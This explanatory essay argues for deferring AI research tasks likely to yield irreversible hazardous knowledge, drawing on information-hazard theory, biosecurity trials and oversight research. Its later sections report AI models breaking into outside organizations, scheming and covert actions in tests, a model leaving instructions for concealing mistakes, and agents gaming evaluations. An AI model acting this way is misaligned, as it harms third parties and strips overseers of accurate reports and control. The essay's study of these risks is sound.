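# Irreversible hazardous knowledge and the case for deferring AI research tasks

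## Two kinds of risk from one AI task

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now contribute to scientific discoveries, some of which could help people cause large-scale harm. Proponents of deferral argue that laboratories should postpone the AI tasks most likely to produce such findings until security and defences improve, while continuing routine AI work. Their argument depends on the difference between a risk that a laboratory runs each time it uses an AI system and a risk that remains after the system has finished.

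An imaginary biomedical laboratory has one very capable AI system and two jobs for it. The first is to rewrite the laboratory's instrument and records software, a few million lines of old code, in a modern programming language. The second is to search experimental data and simulations for undescribed biological mechanisms, in the hope of finding new drug targets.

Either job could go wrong because the system pursues aims that its operators did not intend. During the rewrite, it might plant a hidden way into the laboratory's network. During the search, it might copy itself to outside machines. The *misalignment risk per use* is the chance that a given use ends in catastrophe for this reason. Lesser failures of this kind have already happened. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. There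 is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological-weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. However large the risk is, the laboratory runs it only when it uses the system. If the system behaves well throughout the rewrite, the risk from that use is over. The next use carries its own risk, perhaps under better oversight.

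Now suppose that the system is honest and does exactly what the staff ask. The rewrite produces working software, and if it turns up a security flaw, the laboratory can remove the danger by patching it. The search can produce something worse, because a true and useful mechanism may also show how to make a disease deadlier. Biologists have made such a discovery without AI and without meaning any harm. In 2001 an Australian group looking for a way to control mouse populations published the finding that mousepox virus with one added immune-regulating gene killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) described the worry that the same change might let a reintroduced smallpox virus escape its vaccine.

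The search is a *knowledge-producing task*, one whose main output is a new finding, method or design, whereas the rewrite applies known methods. AI already helps with such tasks. Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI models had helped compose complete working genomes, and 16 of the designs became viruses that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Most findings from such work threaten nobody, but some are *hazardous knowledge*, true information that would help someone cause large-scale harm.

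Hazardous knowledge creates a *standing hazard*, the yearly chance of catastrophe that it adds for as long as it exists and defences against it are incomplete. With an invented figure of one in a thousand per year, the risk accumulates to about 3 per cent over thirty years without better defences, even if the search that produced the finding took a week. The laboratory may be unable to end the exposure, because one well-meaning scientist is enough to release such information irretrievably, according to the 2018 article *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*.

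EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* draws a related distinction. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A step risk arises in moving to a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry cites AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. The biological search involves both kinds, because running it is a step with its own chance of disaster, and a successful run can put the world into a slightly more dangerous state.

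*Deferral* means postponing a task until a stated condition is met, rather than banning it. For instance, the laboratory might decide to run the search once its computers can withstand theft by a foreign intelligence service and companies that sell synthetic DNA screen every order.

### How true information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the field's basic term in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that could itself do harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The definition includes potential dissemination, so a mechanism in a laboratory's locked file already carries an information hazard, because somebody may steal or leak it.

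Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as a blueprint or a genetic sequence. When researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013, they got permission to publish without depositing the sequence that encodes it, because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that withholding the sequence also limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories tested samples, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins failed.

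An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Rivals also learn that the effort is worth making when someone merely demonstrates that a thing is possible.

Already public information can still pose an *attention hazard* when someone points to the potent part of it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a memoir that Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin a biological programme. Bostrom explains that an adversary must search through countless ways of doing harm to find the effective ones, so anyone who narrows the search helps the adversary.

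The laboratory's search could create all of these hazards at once. Its output would contain sequences and a general mechanism, and a ranking of the strongest candidates would save a malicious reader much of the work of sorting through them. The staff might not recognize the danger. Lewis and colleagues observe that even a benign discovery, such as how a common drug works, could help someone adapt a pathogen to resist that drug, and that the people who misuse a finding may be quite different from those who produce it.

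Bostrom wrote that the benefits of information are often so large that the best response to a hazard is to ignore it, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He did not make a general case for secrecy, but the milder responses he listed include investing less in discovering certain kinds of information. Deferral is a version of that response with an end date, or at least an end condition.

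### Why an aligned system does not settle the matter

Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) turns the point about double-edged discoveries into a general argument about AI. He assumes artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can act in the physical world. The imaginary laboratory requires far less capable AI, but part of his reasoning still applies.

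Nielsen begins with the claim that "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use." Quantum mechanics helped bring about semiconductors, much of modern molecular biology, and nuclear weapons, and he holds that humanity could not have had the benefits without the weapons. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, makes a similar point about biology. She told The Irish Times that the information behind a bioweapon is also behind an antidote or a vaccine.

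People will want AI systems that are powerful at seeking truth because helpful truths are so valuable. Nielsen argues that such systems will inevitably uncover dangerous truths that lie close to the useful ones. A developer can train its own system to withhold the dangerous ones, but he thinks this arrangement is unstable. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal with an objective standard, while a safe boundary around the results is complicated and contested, and armies, open-source groups and idealists will each draw it differently. He cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model and made it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. The experiment is stronger evidence about models released for anyone to modify than about a system that a laboratory keeps on its own guarded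 machines.

Nielsen concludes that making each AI system do what its makers intend does not remove the danger, because the danger lies in the destructive power the systems confer, whoever uses it. He also says that alignment work may add to the danger, since well-behaved systems sell better and their sales speed up the whole field.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a more guarded version of that last claim. They argue that misaligned general AI might seize power, and that aligned general AI might faithfully serve someone who wants to do so. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of misuse, but that techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. The misuser they describe, though, is a person giving orders to an AI system. A standing hazard can cause harm without such a person, since well-intentioned staff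 may direct the search and an attacker may read the finding years later without ever using the system.

The best sceptical reply, which Nielsen himself raises, is that institutions have usually dealt with dangerous technologies as they appeared. With ASI's help, they could do so again by controlling synthesis equipment, screening orders for viral sequences and policing the few people who want mass death. Nielsen accepts that this will work in the short term. But he doubts that institutions will always keep up, because they need time to adapt and technical change sometimes comes in jumps that surprise even experts. He adds that defence is not guaranteed to be as easy as attack.

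Deferral makes most sense on a view between the sceptic's and Nielsen's, in which defences can catch up with discovery but need time to do it. If institutions can keep up with discoveries as they come, the laboratory has little reason to wait. If defences will never catch up, the laboratory's condition for resuming will never be met, and the deferral is in effect a ban. Nielsen himself calls for better governance, a pause or slowdown, and stronger defences outside the AI companies, but he does not propose postponing particular tasks.

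### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen's argument relies on an idea from Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent."

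Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction that makes atomic bombs possible. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, and every explanation would have spread the secret. Even if they had all kept quiet, other physicists would have made the same discovery. The world avoided this only because the materials were so hard to produce, which nobody had known in advance.

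Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few actors would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

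Nielsen's version is more extreme, as he acknowledges. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. He names mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, as one candidate. The case for deferral requires much less than either version. A dark grey ball is enough if it appreciably raises the yearly chance of catastrophe.

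The case for deferral does use Bostrom's account of when a vulnerability begins and ends. It begins with a discovery and ends when protective technology makes the damage affordable to prevent, or when the dangerous capability is lost. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. A standing hazard lasts for the same period, and a laboratory that postpones the discovery hopes to shorten that period by making it start later.

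### Waiting for what

People may want to delay a technology for different reasons, which support different policies. One reason is *ordering*, meaning that it would be better for the technology to arrive after some other specific development. For example, cheap desktop machines that print DNA are safer in a world that already has good screening for dangerous sequences. In such cases, a longer delay helps mainly by making the right order more likely.

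Another is *gradualness*. When a technology comes in small steps, people get warning of its dangers and can prepare with some idea of its final form. Someone who cares about this will object to sudden jumps, even late ones.

Distance in time also offers protection. If many kinds of protective work are under way, including norms and institutions that nobody has yet thought to list, almost any delay allows more of it to happen. Delay protects against a wider range of dangers than a planned order does, but it isn't targeted at any specific one.

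Deferral is mainly about ordering, because it ends when its condition is met and not on a date. By this standard, waiting ten years would achieve nothing if the laboratory's security and the screening of DNA orders did not improve in that time. Bostrom argues more generally, in his paper on the vulnerable world, that even if humanity is bound to develop every possible technology, protective ones should ideally come before the destructive ones they guard against. Deferral could even do harm by making progress less gradual, if laboratories held back a whole class of searches and then ran them all in the month the condition was met.

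According to the argument, the imaginary laboratory's staff should have the code rewritten now and postpone the biological search until their condition is met. This conclusion depends on five premises.

1. Nobody can withdraw hazardous knowledge once someone has produced it. Secrecy may limit or slow its spread, but the laboratory cannot count on restoring the earlier state of ignorance.
2. Misalignment risk is run per use, and it falls as oversight improves. Its fall is a reason to delay the rewrite too, so it is the standing hazard that sets the search apart.
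3. Defences against misuse of the finding improve with time. Otherwise the search would release the same yearly hazard whenever the laboratory ran it, and waiting would only move the start.
4. Delay costs less than it saves. Patients who go without a new drug in the meantime belong on one side of this comparison, and the years of exposure avoided belong on the other.
5. Others will not produce the result meanwhile. If a rival does, the hazard begins on the rival's date, and the laboratory has given up the benefits of its own search for little or nothing.

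## Why dangerous knowledge is hard to take back

People can sometimes withdraw hazardous knowledge after someone has produced it. The case for deferral starts from the premise that they never can, which is false if taken literally. A laboratory can delete a file that nobody has read, and there is a serious argument that humanity could partly lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. How much anyone can take back depends mainly on how far a result has spread and how much unwritten skill people need to use it. Some results also stop being dangerous after a while.

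### From a log file to the public record

Suppose the imaginary laboratory's biological search has run overnight and found a mechanism that could make a disease deadlier. In the morning, the finding exists only in the AI system's output and logs. The staff can withdraw it by deleting the output, the logs and every backup, if they know where the copies are. But they must first recognize that the output is dangerous, and somebody usually has to read it to do that.

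A laboratory that deletes a finding still has the system that made it, and anyone who runs the same search on the same data may get the same answer. Developers have tried to keep dangerous material out of AI models from the start, with partial success. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe how the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later retrained the model on such viruses and gave it a modest version of an ability the developers had tried to leave out.

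Once a few staff members have read the finding, withdrawing it depends on their silence, because nobody can delete their memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by the American research organization RAND, describes the same problem for a different kind of secret, ideas about how to build better AI. It points out that such an idea is spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads rather than held in a single file, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is sometimes enough to pass it on. The report lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain one.

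Once somebody writes the finding up, drafts go to co-authors, funders and reviewers, whose email systems make copies. The laboratory still knows who received the drafts and could ask them to destroy them, but it cannot check that they did, or that nobody forwarded a draft first.

When a second group replicates a dangerous finding, it confirms the result and learns how to do the work. Withdrawing the knowledge then requires two institutions, perhaps in two countries, to stop the work and keep quiet. After publication, no one can list everyone who has the information. The journal can retract the paper, but readers keep their copies, and the retraction may attract new readers. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

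News that something is possible can spread before any of the details do. A capable rival can learn that such a search works, and roughly where to look, even if the laboratory never loses a file. A cancelled conference talk or a sudden request for armed guards might be enough. Deleting anything afterward cannot take back the news, which may be the most useful information for a skilled group.

### Sealed results

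A *sealed result* is a finding that a small, secured group has produced and keeps to itself, a middle option between deletion and publication. Sealing allows the decision to run a search to be separate from the decision to release its result. The laboratory could run the search now, study the mechanism in secret, develop a treatment and publish only the treatment. If seals held reliably, the laboratory could have most of the benefit at little risk, and much of the case for deferral would disappear.

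AI companies already hold results of this sort. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reported that American officials had revealed that both OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards. Officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. The discoveries are still secret, but every intelligence service in the world now knows that they exist and who made them. The officials had a reason to speak, because banks and governments are more likely to pay for stronger encryption if they know the old kind is failing, but it is hard to give that warning and keep the discoveries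 completely secret.

The same reports give reason to doubt that the rest of the seal would survive a determined attack. Security assessments cited by the Financial Times rated both companies at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale. A company at that level can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remains vulnerable to states with advanced capabilities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines level five as security that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions". Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers, and said that no leading AI developer had reached the required level.

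These ratings come from two unnamed people and concern the theft of *model weights*, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model. A research finding that fits on one page may be easier to steal than weights, because a thief can photograph or remember it. But it may also be easier to protect, because a laboratory can keep that page on a disconnected computer in a locked room, which a company cannot do with a model that it runs for millions of customers.

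Restricting access to knowledge gives little protection against the people who already have access. In October 2026 American agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Five people familiar with the company's practices told the newspaper that anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one of the newspaper's sources said that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. AI agents can also get past access restrictions. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic's models had been breaking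 into outside organizations since April, and that the company found out only through an audit.

AI companies could guard dangerous knowledge better, but doing so would slow their research. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

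Even wartime military secrecy failed to protect the design of the atomic bomb. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet intelligence learned of Western atomic-bomb research as early as September 1941. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design that the United States tested the next month.

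Famous leaks are a biased sample because historians don't find the secrets that were successfully kept, so nobody can calculate a reliable yearly leak rate from them. Bostrom suggests, without giving measurements, that secrets may leak faster as the gap between the leader and its rivals grows, so that a country might be unable to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. If he is right, findings that an AI system produces far ahead of the rest of the field would also be the hardest to keep secret.

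### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The Soviet bomb is also evidence against full irreversibility. Fuchs had handed over the design, Stalin gave the work top priority, and the Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe. Copying the bomb still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, attribute part of this delay to *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people learn by practice and have not written down. Tacit knowledge exists only in the people who have it, whereas explicit knowledge consists of words and symbols that people can store and send to strangers. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it.

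Building a nuclear weapon required more of this skill than the physicists expected. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Several British scientists worked on the American bomb, yet Britain's attempt to copy it also took longer than the original project and produced a significantly different bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at two American weapons laboratories, who insisted that they still needed human judgement even though their computer programs ran to as many as a million lines. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers left, and they were retiring.

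MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design work stops and the designers die without training successors, "in an important (though qualified) sense nuclear weapons will have been uninvented". The physics would survive in textbooks, but a government that wanted the bomb again would have to repeat something like the original invention, which would take longer and give other countries more time to notice.

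That qualification matters because MacKenzie and Spinardi found nothing to rule out people willing to take short cuts building a crude device reasonably quickly, and they say that South Africa did this to some extent. The need for skill also explains only part of the Soviet delay, because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort.

The argument carries over to biology only in part. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats permanent disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings. A government can close a nuclear weapons laboratory and let its special skills die out. But misusing the imaginary laboratory's mechanism would require growing cells, assembling DNA and handling viruses, which ordinary medical laboratories teach to new students every year and nobody wants to see disappear.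 The need for tacit knowledge may therefore stop untrained people from using a biological finding, but there is no reason to expect the finding to fade as the designers' skill would.

### How far untrained people get

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

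The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants worked alone. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

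The main test was whether participants could complete three tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the group with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

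The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Smaller measures pointed to some benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success in a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after the fact because the completion rates were so low.

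The low success rate in both groups matters more than the difference between them when considering whether dangerous knowledge can be taken back. Everyone had access to the public internet, and 144 of the 153 still failed to finish. Publishing a procedure evidently does not enable most novices to carry it out within eight weeks. The difficulty varied between steps, though. Growing cells was expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves. Nine people completed the whole sequence without a teacher, so the low success rate is not very reassuring if the worry is about a rare, determined individual.

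The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified parts of the work, which made the task easier than it would be in reality. But it probably also made the AI look less useful than it could be, because participants had only four hours of training with language models and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the AI testing organization METR (2026), reported that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. He cautioned that such trials may understate what models can do in the real world, and that this one covered only novices. The imaginary laboratory should worry most about expert teams, who are best able to exploit a stolen finding, but studies of whether AI helps such teams with new designs would be much harder to run.

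It also tested models that are now old, the newest of which came out in August 2025. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have followed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices only had to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection concluded that neither its own model nor the rival Kimi K3 gave novices material help, but conceded that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the trial cannot rule out much. Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

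### Whether machines will supply the skill

One reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that AI systems and robots may soon provide the skills that untrained people lack, but how far this is true depends on the kind of skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal kinds. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. Somatic knowledge is in the hands and senses, and people pick up communal knowledge by belonging to a group that does the work.

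Language models are already good at supplying knowledge that others left unwritten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and help with troubleshooting by video and audio in real time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who used models on computer-based biology problems often matched or outperformed experts. Chan and colleagues report that the novices in that study were 4.16 times as accurate with models as people with the internet alone. They also describe an analysis that argues tacit barriers are overstated and found that current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. Users still have to carry out such guidance themselves, which is where most of the novices in the Boston trial failed.

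Robots may take over some of the handwork. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks to look for a cheaper way to produce proteins. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the model and the laboratory together designed the experiments, carried them out and interpreted the results, and that they reduced the cost by 40 per cent. The project ran more than 36,000 experiments. Buntz (2026) points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the AI was not responsible for all of the gains. Chan and colleagues describe another system, BioMARS, in which AI agents and a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

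*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that some automated laboratories are tightly integrated but can do only a narrow range of physical work, while more dexterous ones are hard to link to an AI agent. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) said they judge problems by sight, touch and even smell, and that planning a whole experiment requires detailed knowledge of their own laboratory's layout. One said AI could help only with small pieces of a plan.

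Machines now supply part of the missing skill, and their share is growing. This weakens the case for uninvention because engineers who teach a robot to do a technician's manual work turn tacit knowledge into a file, which remains after the technician retires and which a thief can copy. For now, the owner of an automated laboratory can check what a customer wants to make and refuse the job, which is a useful control. But a thief who lacks the skill to use a stolen finding this year may be able to use it later, without any further leak.

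### Hazards that expire and hazards that last

In some cases, the need for secrecy also ends. If the imaginary laboratory's code rewrite reveals a security flaw, knowing about the flaw is dangerous only until the owners of the affected computers install a patch. Some owners are slow, so the danger declines over months or years. A general method for finding such flaws remains dangerous after the patch, because it works on other programs too. Knowledge of a biological mechanism can stay dangerous for decades, until there is a vaccine, a treatment or some other defence against what it makes possible.

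The encryption discoveries lie somewhere in between. New encryption protects only messages sent after it is adopted. Foreign intelligence services may already be collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". The messages they have stored will become harmless only as the secrets in them become outdated.

A dangerous result has to stay sealed for as long as it remains dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a sealed result has a 5 per cent chance of leaking each year. The chance of a leak is about 10 per cent over two years, which might be long enough to patch a software flaw, and about 79 per cent over thirty years. With the same security, a laboratory could reasonably seal a software flaw but would have little hope of sealing a biological method, which may stay dangerous for decades.

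The irreversibility of hazardous knowledge is therefore a matter of degree. A laboratory can usually destroy a result that exists only in its own files if it acts before people have read the result and word has got out. It can keep a result secret when a few people know it, but the longer the hazard lasts, the more likely the secret is to get out. Once others have replicated or published the work, nobody can withdraw what they wrote down, and protection depends on the skill and materials that misuse requires and on any existing defences. That protection can be substantial against novices, is weaker against trained people, and will probably shrink as laboratories automate. On this account, running a search commits the laboratory to keeping a secret but does not in itself make the knowledge irreversible, so deferral is most useful where the hazard is likely to outlast the secret.

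## Whether misalignment risk falls with better oversight

The second premise in the case for deferral is that delaying a task lowers its misalignment risk. Each use of an AI system carries its own risk, which depends on the oversight available at the time. If the imaginary laboratory waits until 2028 to rewrite its software, it can use the tests and monitoring tools available then, and the chance of catastrophe should be smaller than it is now.

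Both halves of this premise need qualifying. Uses of one model are less separate than "per use" suggests, and OpenAI's leading model in September 2026 behaved better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor.

### What could lower the risk

Developers can make a system less likely to attempt something harmful, mainly through training, or they can get better at catching the attempt. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a project with the testing organization Apollo Research on *scheming*, in which a system pretends to be aligned while pursuing a hidden agenda. OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for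 o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautioned that the models may have behaved better partly because they recognized the tests.

Developers also test systems in situations designed to provoke known kinds of misbehaviour. For instance, they may forbid an action that would make a task easier and see whether the system takes it anyway. Some developers use other AI agents to look for problems that fixed tests don't cover.

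While a system is in use, people and programs can monitor what it does. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and a monitor can read these steps alongside the actions. *Interpretability* methods read the model's internal states directly, so they may still help when the written reasoning is incomplete. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring, starting with probes of a model's internal activations and continuing with AI reviewers and investigating agents. People handle the response.

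### How separate the uses are

A takeover by a misaligned system could be as irreversible as a leaked discovery, so the argument cannot assume that misalignment does only repairable damage. Unlike a rewrite, a search can leave a lasting danger even when it is honest and successful.

However, the staff cannot be sure that the rewrite was honest. If the system planted a hidden way into the network in March, it might not use it until November, so the risk from the March job lasts until somebody finds the flaw or replaces the software. OpenAI has described a similar threat to its own research, in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model could alter results or introduce vulnerabilities into research software in ways that look like ordinary work, and the damage could weaken the safety measures for later models.

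This delayed risk resembles a standing hazard, but better oversight can still reduce it. A laboratory that keeps its logs and code can review them again when better monitors are available. Better monitoring can't undo the release of hazardous knowledge, because a published mechanism can't be made secret again.

Uses of the same model can also fail together. Suppose a laboratory plans ten jobs, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent.

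Now suppose that one model does all ten jobs, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance that its training left it misaligned, in which case it will cause a catastrophe whichever job it gets. Each job alone still carries a 1 per cent risk, but the total for all ten is also 1 per cent, because the first job already exposes the laboratory to the whole risk.

Postponing one of the ten independent jobs lowers the total risk by about 0.9 percentage points, but when the ten jobs share a model, postponing one does not lower it as long as the other nine go ahead. If the imaginary laboratory's staff run the rewrite now, they may therefore gain little protection against misalignment by postponing the search. They would have to stop using the model or replace it with a better one. The main reason to postpone the search in particular therefore has to be the standing hazard.

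Real systems fall between these two cases. A misaligned model may cause harm only when a task gives it the access and opportunity to do so. A search that needs outside databases and laboratory equipment might provide more of both than a rewrite does.

When uses share a cause of failure, the earlier ones can also provide evidence about the later ones. Suppose a misaligned model would misbehave in some minor, visible way in one job out of ten. Ten jobs without visible misbehaviour would then lower the chance that the model is misaligned from 1 per cent to about 0.35 per cent. But a misaligned model that behaves well until the stakes are high would pass the same ten jobs, so they would provide no evidence against this kind of misalignment.

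One use of a model can also directly influence another. While training its GPT-5.6 Sol model, OpenAI found many instances of the model leaving instructions on how to conceal mistakes for later runs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A laboratory that plans to run a hundred agents together may therefore underestimate its risk if it tests them one at a time.

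### Evidence that oversight can improve

Some of the best evidence that the risk can fall comes from AI systems that do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false).

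Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one specialized processor to train a model with the method. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests of the fault, and the agent used the scores to plan its next attempt.

Chen and colleagues took several precautions against meaningless gains. They combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method got an overall score of zero if there was even one test it didn't improve. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents, to check whether the improvement extended beyond the tests the agents were working on.

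The leading method for each fault beat the original model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

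The comparison with people overstates the agents' advantage. The 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing its score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers.

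Most of the experiments used small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, but the agents also succeeded in longer runs on models with 32 and 72 billion. In an early trial on a much more capable system, agents retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The retrained model nearly matched the released version's scores on the ten faults, but the trial didn't measure any other aspect of its alignment.

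All ten faults already had tests that could measure progress. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test would score well from the start, so the agents would see nothing to fix. Monitoring also found that agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents had built training data to imitate a test, and others had hidden a step that broke the rules.

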